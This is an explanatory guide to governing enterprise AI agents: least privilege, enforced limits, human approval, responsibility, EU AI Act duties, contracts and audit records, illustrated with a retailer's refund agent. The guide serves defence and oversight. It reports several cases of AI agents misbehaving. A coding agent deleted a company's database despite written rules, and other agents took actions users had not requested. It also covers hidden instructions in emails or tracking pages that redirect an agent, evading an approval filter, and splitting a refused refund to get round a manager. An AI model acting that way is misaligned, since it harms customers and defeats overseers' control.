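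IMDA also advises companies to issue all agent identities from one central system, which lets them find agents no longer in use and remove their access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities, which include ordinary service accounts and access tokens as well as agents, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. The PocketOS token was a machine identity whose owner had misjudged what it could do.

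The agent should then get only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The refund agent needs to read orders and warehouse scans and send money back to the original payment method, but it doesn't need to see staff records or change prices. The agent can also have "just-in-time" access, where it receives a permission for one task and loses it when the task ends, so a stolen key soon becomes useless.

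Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, applies this to its own payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those terms. The retailer could similarly issue a permission that covers one order and expires when the case closes.

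### Where ordinary logins fall short

Most login systems are designed for accounts that each have one user, whose permissions rarely change. An agent, however, may use a single account to serve many people. Suppose the retailer lets shop staff use the refund agent, and a trainee who may refund up to 50 euros asks it to refund 150. The payment system checks only the agent's account, which is allowed to make the payment, so the trainee can exceed the limit her employer set.

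IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. To apply it here, the payment system has to check both who made the request and which agent passed it on, then use the lower of their two limits, which for the trainee is 50 euros. The same rule has to apply to reading, or she could ask the agent to summarise orders she isn't allowed to open.

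Agents that start other agents cause a different problem. The refund agent might start a second agent to read a courier's tracking pages. If it hands over its own key, an agent that reads text from outside the company can issue refunds. If the second agent has its own identity and can only look up parcels, a malicious instruction on a tracking page can't reach the payment tool through that agent. The second agent could still send back a false report, so the refund agent should treat its answer as outside data.

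Each handover also makes it harder to tell who asked for what. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, where a second model can approve or block actions in place of a person. That model compares each action with the user's request. Inside a sub-agent, however, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while it is still possible to tell whether the user asked for it, and checks the sub-agent's actions again when the sub-agent returns its results.

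Shared rules in this area are at an early stage. In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how companies should revoke its keys. The centre has since published a summary of the replies and is still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

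### Enforced limits, prompted limits and filters

PocketOS's written rules told the agent not to guess and never to run irreversible commands in git, a system that tracks versions of code, unless a user asked. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken, so the model had evidently received them. The git rule also didn't cover deleting a storage volume through a web request, which isn't a git command. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

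A limit in the token system would have held even if nobody had thought of volumes when writing the rules. IMDA recommends such fixed limits especially for high-risk actions. It also says that when an agent must follow a set procedure, building the order of steps into the software is more robust than describing it in the prompt. The retailer's payment software, for example, can look up the warehouse scan itself before it releases money.

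Some risks are too varied for a fixed rule. For example, no list of forbidden words will catch every reply that threatens a customer or promises something the retailer can't deliver. A filter that uses a second model can judge such cases, though it will get some wrong. Anthropic's filter for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

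In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. A filter at the retailer could make the same mistake with a manager's note to "sort this customer out". The filter is useful for judging the agent's emails, but a fixed check is better for the refund limit, because comparing a refund with the limit doesn't require interpreting anyone's wishes.

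A fixed rule can also depend on a model without anyone noticing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a system that let users ban whole categories of action, such as deleting things. The software enforced the ban strictly, but a language model decided which tools belonged in each category. In a simulation, 14% of the tools that a ban should have stopped got through because the model had miscategorized them.

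### Deciding what an agent may do alone

Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent to handle its IT tickets, sorted the tickets by severity, reversibility and how realistic human review would be. The agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, but the employee who opened the ticket still has to confirm the proposed fix.

The 30% that need an engineer's approval include corrections to the company's chart of accounts, where a mistake does moderate damage and is only partly reversible. The agent doesn't do the last 10%, but Dayos may let it do some of that work later if safeguards improve.

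The sorting is a weak point. The first group includes "access requests" and the last includes "permission modifications", although giving someone access usually means changing a permission. The agent reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is, so a misreading or a cleverly worded request could move a dangerous ticket into the group that no engineer checks. Dayos could guard against this by giving the agent an account that can't perform anything in the last group, so that a misfiled ticket would fail.

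The retailer can sort its refund agent's work in the same way. Until now, the agent has been able to issue refunds of up to 100 euros without approval. Suppose 1,500 requests a month exceed 100 euros and 300 of those exceed 200. At half a minute each, managers would spend 12.5 hours a month on approvals with a 100-euro limit and 2.5 hours with a 200-euro limit. The retailer raises the limit to 200 euros so that managers can review the largest refunds properly, and accepts that 1,200 smaller refunds a month will go out without their review. It changes the limit in its behavioural standard and its payment software at the same time.

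| Request | What the agent may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a scanned return, with no more than 200 euros refunded on the order in total | Pay alone | Payment software checks the scan, the total and the original payment method |
| Refund a scanned return, bringing the order's total above 200 euros | Ask a manager and wait | Payment software holds the money until a manager approves that order and amount |
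| Refund an item that has no scan | Pass the case to staff | Payment software rejects the agent's payment |
| Change a customer's bank details | Never | The agent's account can't edit them |
| Anything else | Decline and report it | The agent has no permission unless someone adds one |

The order of the checks matters when a request fits more than one row. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first, then automatic approvals, and sending the rest to a person. An email that asks for a 40-euro refund and a new bank account should therefore not be approved automatically just because the refund is small.

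A ban on changing bank details makes sense even though staff can change them back in a minute. A thief who gets his own account number onto a customer's file can wait for an ordinary refund to be sent to it, and every later step will look normal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who sees only the last step.

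The limit of 200 euros per order also doesn't stop an attacker who uses many orders. The retailer should add a daily limit, perhaps 1.5 times what the agent pays on a normal day, and have the software stop all payments when the agent reaches it.

### Whether a human in the loop makes an agent safe

The second row of the table depends on a manager's approval. Such approvals are meant to let a person check each risky action before it happens and refuse the bad ones. This works only if the request reaches someone who understands it, has time to consider it and can refuse it.

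Many approval requests never reach a person because the user has turned them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. Because these are all reports of accidents, they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. The retailer can avoid this problem by not letting the managers who answer approval requests turn them off.

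When a request does arrive, the reviewer may not understand what approving it will do. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups, gave each group a different amount of information, and asked each volunteer to approve or deny 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
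| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because the margin of error for the difference between the last two rows includes zero. Even the best group approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, although on average half the requests they saw were harmful. A manager who sees one harmful request a month has less reason to be suspicious.

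At the retailer, a request that reads "Refund 240 euros on order 5512?" is an example of the first row. It should also show the warehouse scan, the earlier refunds on the order and the rule that applies. The payment software should supply these facts, because an attacker who controls the agent could have it write the manager a reassuring summary.

Reviewers do worse under time pressure and after working with an agent that is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. IMDA notes that this tendency grows when a system has been reliable in the past.

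Anthropic had a research firm test how often people catch dangerous commands when answering permission requests. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and answered requests along the way. In each session, the firm replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's filter blocked 89% of the same commands. If the filter and the testers had both checked every command, together they would have blocked 943, six more than the filter alone.

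Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had made the filter the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a company's engineers. But these two facts alone can't easily explain a fall from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session, and the fall suggests the number of requests matters a great deal. Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Plans may need more changes, though people may also read more carefully when a decision is rarer and clearly matters.

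Reviewers often approve actions that go beyond the user's request, even when they are free to refuse. In Yan's study, people who didn't work in software spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. The assistant asked 34 of them to approve every action, including seven that the user had not requested. They granted 40% of the requests for those seven, and 30 of them let the assistant phone an airport although nobody had asked it to. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made them more relaxed.

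Another group in the study set rules in advance and stopped even fewer of these actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This only postponed the decision, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. The retailer should settle as many cases as it can in the table and reserve approval for those that depend on a manager's judgement.

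A refusal must also stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. If a manager turns down a 240-euro refund and the agent submits two for 120 euros each, it has ignored her decision, even though it did not issue the refund she rejected. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. At the retailer, a refusal should block further refunds on that order until a person reopens it. If no manager is available, the payment should wait, in line with IMDA's advice to deny actions when the approval process fails.

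Human approval can therefore catch some bad actions, but it can't make an unsafe agent safe. It works best when reviewers face only a small number of important decisions, can see the evidence on screen, and fixed limits already block the worst outcomes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its filter scored better.

### Keeping approvals few and reviewers attentive

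Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows one way to reduce approval requests. By default, it reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them or run shell commands. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run shell commands can be permanent for a project or a command. Teams can loosen the settings for a prototype and tighten them for anything connected to live systems.

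The permanent approvals are the riskiest part of this design. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, and the same could be true of a click on "always allow". Tencent partly addresses this by asking again when a command looks suspicious, such as a familiar one with a second instruction added, but this works only if the software detects the difference. A refund approval at the retailer should cover one order and one amount, and lapse if either changes.

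The retailer also has to check its reviewers. IMDA suggests tracking how long they take to respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, which is called the override rate. Suppose a manager approved 297 of last month's 300 requests and took a median of four seconds. Her 1% override rate is a warning sign, but it would also be the right rate if 99% of the agent's proposals were correct. The four-second median is harder to explain, because she could hardly have read the scan record and the earlier refunds in that time.

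The retailer would learn more by comparing managers. If the software assigns requests at random and the manager rejects 1% while her colleagues reject 5%, the agent's quality is unlikely to explain the gap, provided there are enough requests to rule out chance. The retailer can also include a few requests she should refuse and see whether she does.

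## Who is responsible: model provider, platform, builder or deployer

Finance still wants to know who was responsible for the 80-euro refund, which can mean three things. An engineer on the in-house team was responsible for the task of connecting the agent to the warehouse scans. The head of customer service, whose department the agent acts for, is accountable for the refund, which means having to explain it and put it right. The retailer itself would probably be legally liable, meaning it would have to pay if someone took the matter to court.

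The retailer can hand over a task much more easily than accountability or liability. It could hire a contractor to write the scan check, but the head of customer service would still have to explain to finance why the check was missing. A court would decide liability from the law and the contracts, regardless of the retailer's organisation chart. IMDA's framework likewise keeps accountability with the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it.

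Janssen (2026) warns in *From Battlefield to Boardroom* that responsibility can move between developer, vendor, deployer, user and board without anyone reassigning it before launch. At the retailer, the engineer might assume that the payment company rejects any refund that lacks a scan, while the payment company assumes that the retailer has already checked for one.

### The chain behind one refund

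Six kinds of party stand behind an agent in IMDA's account. What each can see depends partly on its contracts, but the usual position at the retailer would be this:

| Party | At the retailer | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | How it trained and tested the model | The model's behaviour; when old versions end |
| Platform provider | The cloud company that runs the model | Traffic, errors and account settings | Hosting, built-in filters, default settings |
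| System builder | The in-house team | Instructions, code and tool requests | Instructions, tools and checks |
| Tool provider | The payment company and the courier | Requests that reach its own tool | What the tool accepts and returns |
| Deployer | The retailer | Payments, complaints and stock losses | The refund rules, the limits, and whether the agent runs at all |
| User | Staff and customers | Their own cases | What they ask for and what they report |

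No party in the table can see every step from an email to a refund. The model provider knows it has changed the model but has never read the refund rules. The retailer can see that refunds are going wrong but not what changed in training.

The retailer is both builder and deployer, so it has the agent's instructions, code and tool requests. If it had bought the agent ready-made, the vendor would have these, and the retailer might see only emails and payments. IMDA warns that buyers of such agents can find it hard to learn what information an agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, and how the vendor stores and uses the data.

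### Who answers to the customer

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia issued an early ruling on this question in February 2024, in Moffatt v. Air Canada. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. He applied after his trip, and Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on another page of the same website, ruled out claims after travel.

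Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

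The Air Canada case was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But if a company is liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also be liable for what its agent does. If the refund agent promises a customer 60 days to return a coat and the policy allows 30, the retailer should expect to honour the promise or argue about it in court. The tribunal didn't decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier.

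Outsiders may also be able to sue a supplier. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying that employers using its screening software had rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which in law means someone to whom they had delegated a task. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claims to go forward as a collective action. Neither order decided whether Workday had discriminated, and the software screened applicants and was not an AI agent like the refund agent. But the orders suggest that a vendor can be liable as well as the company that uses its product.

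The law firm Steptoe argues in *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* that agents strain liability rules because those rules typically assume clearly defined roles. A company can at least clarify its own roles before a dispute starts.

### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act divides many of its duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider can be anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page. The provider is therefore not necessarily the company that trained the model. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* again defines a deployer as whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal use. The retailer built the refund agent and uses it, so it is both. The company that trained the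 model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

The Act has no category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and models cover them, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains. The division of duties that people usually cite is in Articles 25 and 26, which concern high-risk systems and do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

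The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, reports that the standards bodies had by then published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the availability of standards and guidance, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recounts, but lawmakers chose fixed calendar dates instead.

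Other parts of the Act do apply now, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and several affect the refund agent:

- The bans on practices such as harmful manipulation have applied since February 2025. Two more, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, started on 2 December 2026.
- The retailer must support the AI literacy of staff who work with the agent. Since the July amendment, it no longer has to ensure a sufficient level, only to take measures that help people learn.
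- Providers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026. These bind the company that trained the model.
- Since 2 August 2026, people have had a right to know when they are dealing with AI. The provider must see to this, as the Commission stated when it opened its consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations (2026).

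The retailer is the agent's provider, so it must tell people they are dealing with AI and can't leave that to the model company. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the notice must come at the start of the first interaction unless the use of AI is already obvious. For an agent that answers emails, that means its first reply. The agent also generates text, so the retailer should check whether that text needs machine-readable marks. The grace period for certain older systems to add them ended on 2 December.

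### Which agents count as high-risk

Most enterprise agents are probably not high-risk in the legal sense. Apart from AI in regulated products, the category covers only specific uses within eight areas, among them employment, education and essential services. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May and which are not binding. Applied to some common agents, it gives these results:

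| Agent's job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund returned goods | No | Not on the list |
| Reset staff passwords | No | Not on the list |
| Sort CVs or rank applicants | Yes | Recruitment |
| Evaluate employees' performance | Yes | Management of workers |
| Judge whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | Creditworthiness |
| Judge a company's credit from its own accounts | No | The credit rule covers only natural persons |
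| Price a person's health insurance | Yes | Insurance risk and pricing |

A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the list if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Systems that profile people do not qualify.

Adding human approval doesn't remove an agent from the Act's high-risk list. A hiring agent stays on the list even if every recommendation goes to a manager, because the Act requires human oversight of such systems and doesn't exempt them for having it. Splitting the work between several agents doesn't change the classification either, because the Commission would assess agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

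The purpose a provider gives a system, including in its sales material, determines the system's risk class. If a vendor advertises an agent for any office task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose. Terms of service that forbid hiring decisions wouldn't be enough if the vendor's examples showed the agent choosing applicants.

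An agent that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk can still do great damage. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing work that isn't on the Act's high-risk list, and the refund agent can pay out money every day without falling into that category. The retailer therefore can't use the Act's classification in place of its own risk assessment.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

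Suppose the retailer also buys an agent that ranks job applicants. The vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, from December 2027 the retailer will have to follow the vendor's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the agent, keep the agent's logs, and tell staff and applicants that the agent is in use. If the retailer has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay.

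The vendor has the heavier duties of a provider, but the retailer can take them on. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one so that it remains high-risk, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. A retailer might buy a general customer service agent and later have it decide which customers can pay in instalments. If that involves judging their creditworthiness, the retailer has become the provider of a high-risk system.

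The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new provider. Since the July amendment, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a vendor doesn't have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The retailer should look for such a statement before giving an agent it has bought a new job, because it could otherwise end up with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them.

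The meaning of "substantial modification" will matter a great deal for agents because they change often. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on the term. The definition also affects older systems, since a high-risk agent in private use before December 2027 comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that rushes to launch a hiring agent in November 2027 to avoid the rules could become subject to them with the agent's first major redesign.

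### Whether duties should follow control

Much of this reflects the principle that duties should fall on whoever controls the risk. The reasoning is that some party controls each risk and can reduce it more cheaply than anyone else, and that a duty gives that party a reason to do so.

Control of an agent is often divided, though. If the refund agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email, the model provider controls how well the model resists, the in-house team controls which tools the agent can call, and the retailer sets the payment limit. Each could have reduced the loss, so asking who controlled the risk doesn't identify one responsible party. Asking who controls a particular safeguard works better, because only the model provider can retrain the model and only the retailer can decide how much the agent may pay.

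The party that can most easily reduce a risk may also not be the one that created it. No provider can yet make a model resist every hidden instruction, but an engineer at the retailer can write a daily limit in an afternoon to cap its losses. It would be odd to excuse the retailer from doing so because the weakness was in someone else's model.

A duty also changes behaviour only if the party that holds it hears about failures and bears some of their cost. A model provider won't learn about an unreturned coat unless the retailer reports it, and paying 80 euros is unlikely to change how the provider trains its next model. The principle therefore needs rules on reporting and payment.

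Dividing responsibility among these parties works worst for the customer. Someone who is owed a refund can't find out whether a model, a prompt or a payment system caused the mistake, and shouldn't have to. She dealt with the retailer, so the retailer should answer to her and then settle the cost with its suppliers.

Control is a good guide to who should do which task, but the customer should be able to hold the retailer to account even for mistakes the retailer had no means of preventing. A small retailer could object that it would have to pay for these mistakes alone, because large suppliers will refuse to share the cost. The objection has some force, since many buyers have little bargaining power. But the retailer chose to use the agent, profits from it and can switch it off, while the customer has none of these options.

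### When the model changes and the deployer does nothing

Suppose the model provider updates the model under the same product name. The retailer has changed nothing, but its refund agent starts telling customers, incorrectly, that they can't return sale items. The retailer's payment software blocks wrong payments, but it can't detect a refund that the agent should have requested and didn't. If 400 emails a month concern sale items and the agent wrongly turns away a quarter of them, 100 customers a month will lose money they are owed.

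The model provider caused the change, but it couldn't have tested for this error because it doesn't know the retailer's rules. The retailer knows the rules, but it didn't know about the change, so it had no reason to look for a new fault that day.

Before the update, the model provider should announce it, describe known changes in behaviour and keep the old version available long enough for its customers to test the new one. The retailer should use a fixed version if the platform offers one, and switch only after retesting the agent. After the update, only the retailer can both see the complaints and stop the agent, so a fault that runs for three months is mostly its own failure. It owes the 100 customers their refunds whoever is at fault.

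If the provider gave no notice and offered no fixed version, the retailer has a good argument that the provider should pay part of the cost of finding and correcting the errors. Whether it can recover anything depends largely on the contract.

IMDA's case studies describe a sensible way of handling model changes at PwC Singapore. The team that builds the company's agents also watches for these changes and introduces updates through the normal change process, so the employees who use the agents don't have to watch for changes themselves.

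### What to put in the contract

IMDA advises deployers to set out each party's obligations in their contracts, particularly on security, performance and data protection. For the refund agent, the most useful term is notice of changes. The contract could require 30 days' notice of a new model version, with the old one available throughout. It should define a change by its effect on behaviour, because a provider may alter a filter or a default setting without giving the model a new version number.

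The retailer also needs records from the platform. Its own software logs the agent's tool requests, but only the platform can show which model version answered a given email or whether a built-in filter intervened. A company that buys a finished agent needs more from its vendor, including the log of every tool call. IMDA also suggests asking for scoped access keys and a separate identity for each agent.

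Test results help if the contract entitles the retailer to know what the supplier tested, on which version, and what failed. A statement that the model "passed safety testing" has little value. Even detailed results won't cover the rule on sale items, so the retailer still has to run its own tests.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, but only from the claims it specifies. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products, provided they used the built-in safeguards. That promise doesn't cover a wrong refund. Contracts can also cap what the supplier pays. If the retailer pays 1,000 euros a month for the model and the cap is a year's fees, it can recover at most 12,000 euros. A fault that makes the agent refund damaged returns in full, at a cost of 6,000 euros a month, would reach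 that cap in two months.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 will require a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and services, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added fines for breaking this duty. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms. The refund agent isn't high-risk, so its suppliers have no such obligation, but the retailer can ask them for the same information and access.

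A large supplier may refuse to change its standard terms for one retailer. In that case, IMDA advises the company to reconsider whether the deployment is still within its risk tolerance and, if necessary, to find another solution or narrow the agent's job. If the platform won't give notice of changes, the retailer could let the agent draft refusals but have staff send them.

### Keeping a vendor's agent in its own system

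Companies also acquire agents when a vendor adds one to software they already use. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts such agents by default to the vendor's own system. According to IMDA's case study, MSD does this because vendors test their agents within their own products, while actions across several companies' products may have been tested much less.

The retailer could apply this to an agent built into its customer database. That agent could summarise complaints there but, like the agent that reads courier pages, couldn't call the refund tool. It could still damage the customer records, so containment limits where harm can occur but doesn't prevent it.

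MSD's internal review also depends on how independently an agent acts, rated on a five-level scale. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the top go to the company's technical architects. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place. The case study describes the design but gives no figures on incidents.

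### Roles inside the company

PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a three-agent system, which drafts sections of internal reports, among four parties. A use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate need, and remains accountable for its responsible use. The technology risk team advises on risks and controls. The AI Factory, PwC's development team, builds and monitors the system. The employees who use the drafts check and approve them before anyone relies on them.

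The split works because one person remains accountable while others advise, build and check. It doesn't transfer directly to the refund agent, because a PwC employee reads every draft but nobody checks a 90-euro refund before it is paid. The retailer has to replace that human check with automatic payment checks and regular reviews of a sample of refunds.

It also needs someone to check the people who run the controls. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers of general-purpose models must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which is an independent check that the arrangements work. PwC's use case owner resembles the risk owner, and its risk team provides support. None of PwC's four roles clearly covers assurance, although PwC may provide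 it through its wider governance. The code doesn't bind the retailer, but if the retailer copies PwC's roles, it could easily leave out assurance by accident.

Janssen proposes finding gaps like this by tracing who can explain a decision, intervene, override it, approve it and repair the harm. He presents this test as part of a design that nobody has yet validated. He reserves the full procedure for major AI commitments, but the tracing itself takes little effort. For the coat refund, the in-house team could explain the payment from its logs, but the retailer might find that nobody had authority to stop the agent on a Sunday.

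In the table below, each duty has one accountable owner, even where several people do the work. The retailer should write the names of the owner and a deputy beside each title. Internal audit is accountable for the attempts to break the controls. The security team may carry out those attempts, but it also manages the agent's permissions and shouldn't judge its own work.

| Duty | Accountable owner | Who does the work or supplies what it needs |
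|---|---|---|
| Approve the launch and accept or refuse the residual risk | Chief operating officer | Risk, legal and security staff advise |
| Set the refund rules and keep them current | Head of customer service | Finance and legal staff comment |
| Build the agent and tell customers that it is AI | Head of the agent team | Engineers; legal staff check the notice |
| Keep the payment checks and limits working | Head of payments | Payment engineers and the payment company |
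| Grant, review and remove the agent's permissions | Head of security | The identity team |
| Ensure that competent managers decide on refunds above 200 euros | Head of customer service | Trained managers |
| Watch for model changes and decide when to switch | Head of the agent team | The model and platform providers give notice |
| Obtain notice, records and test results from suppliers | Head of procurement | Legal staff negotiate |
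| Keep the audit records | Head of IT operations | Engineers and the platform provider |
| Have someone try to break the controls, and report the results | Head of internal audit | Security staff or outside testers |
| Make sure that someone can stop the agent at any hour | Head of IT operations | The manager on duty |
| Answer complaints and repay customers | Head of customer service | Customer service staff |

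## Audit records: what must be kept to reconstruct an action

When the finance team looks into the 80-euro refund, it relies on the files the retailer saved at the time. Those files are an audit record if an outsider could use them to establish what the agent did, what input it acted on, which rule and permission applied, and who approved the action. The test is whether an outsider could do this because in-house staff can fill gaps from memory, and they may have left by the time anyone asks.

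Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, distinguishes knowing what an agent is allowed to do from being able to prove what it did. Finance can see from the retailer's permission settings that the agent could refund up to 100 euros at the time, but not why it refunded 80 euros for this coat.

### What does not count as an audit record

In a debugging log, programmers record whatever helps them find faults, and they can usually change or delete the entries. Cheng and colleagues print a sample log from their illustrative customer service email agent. It records the model's name, the completion of an email, and a request for approval with the model's reasons for deciding that approval was needed. Those entries could be enough for a programmer, but someone investigating a complaint would also need the text of the email that the reviewer saw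 and the version of the agent's instructions, neither of which is in the sample. The framework itself calls for more, including a record of the agent's objectives, permissions and configuration at the start of each run.

A live monitoring alarm set to go off at 30 refunds in a minute may stop a theft, but it may record only the time it went off. IMDA lists stopping an agent in real time, debugging and regular audits as separate purposes, and advises companies to decide what to log based on the purpose.

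System documentation describes how the agent is supposed to work. It might state that the agent looks up a warehouse scan before each refund, but that doesn't establish that the agent looked one up for the coat.

An agent's explanation of its action is more text generated by the model, and it can be convincing but wrong. It is the easiest material to mistake for a record because it reads like a witness statement.

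### One refund, recorded in full

Here is a complete record for the coat, with invented details. The retailer's limit for refunds without approval was still 100 euros at the time.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | Refund agent 01, release 4.2 | Which agent acted? |
| Model and prompt version | Model version of 15 August; instructions version 17 | What was it running on, and what had the team told it to do? |
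| Person acted for | Customer service department; permission to refund up to 100 euros per order, granted by the head of security on 1 June | On whose authority did it act? |
| Input and its source | Customer's email 70318, from outside the company, quoting return number 2086; warehouse reply: "Return 2086 scanned 6 November" | What did the agent have in front of it, and where did each part come from? |
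| Tool call with parameters | Issue refund: order 4471, 80.00 euros, original card | What exactly did it try to do? |
| Result | Accepted by the payment company as payment 55190 | What happened outside the agent? |
| Policy decision | Refund rules version 3: order total 80 euros, limit 100, allowed; no check of the scan | Which rule did the software apply, and how? |
| Approval | None required | Who approved it? |
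| Time | 9 November 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | When did it happen? |
| Link to parent action | Case 9034, opened by email 70318; the warehouse lookup has the same parent | What set this action off? |

Finance can now work out what happened. Return 2086 is a real parcel, but the warehouse's files show that it belongs to order 3920, from a different customer. The customer quoted someone else's return number, the agent looked it up, and nothing compared it with the order. The warehouse system's data was accurate, and the email contained no hidden instruction. The retailer has to make its payment software check that the return belongs to the order being refunded.

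Without a record of where the return number came from, finance couldn't tell whether the customer had supplied it or the model had made it up, and those two faults need different fixes. An attack can also succeed without leaving a sign in the agent's final reply, so the retailer has to keep the inputs and tool calls as well as the outgoing emails.

The input entry should identify the version of each document the agent read. In one of IMDA's case studies, the compliance software company Cyber Sierra found that its questionnaire agent gave inaccurate answers when its files held several versions of a document, some of them expired. If the refund agent reads last year's returns policy, a reviewer couldn't detect the mistake from a record that lists only "returns policy".

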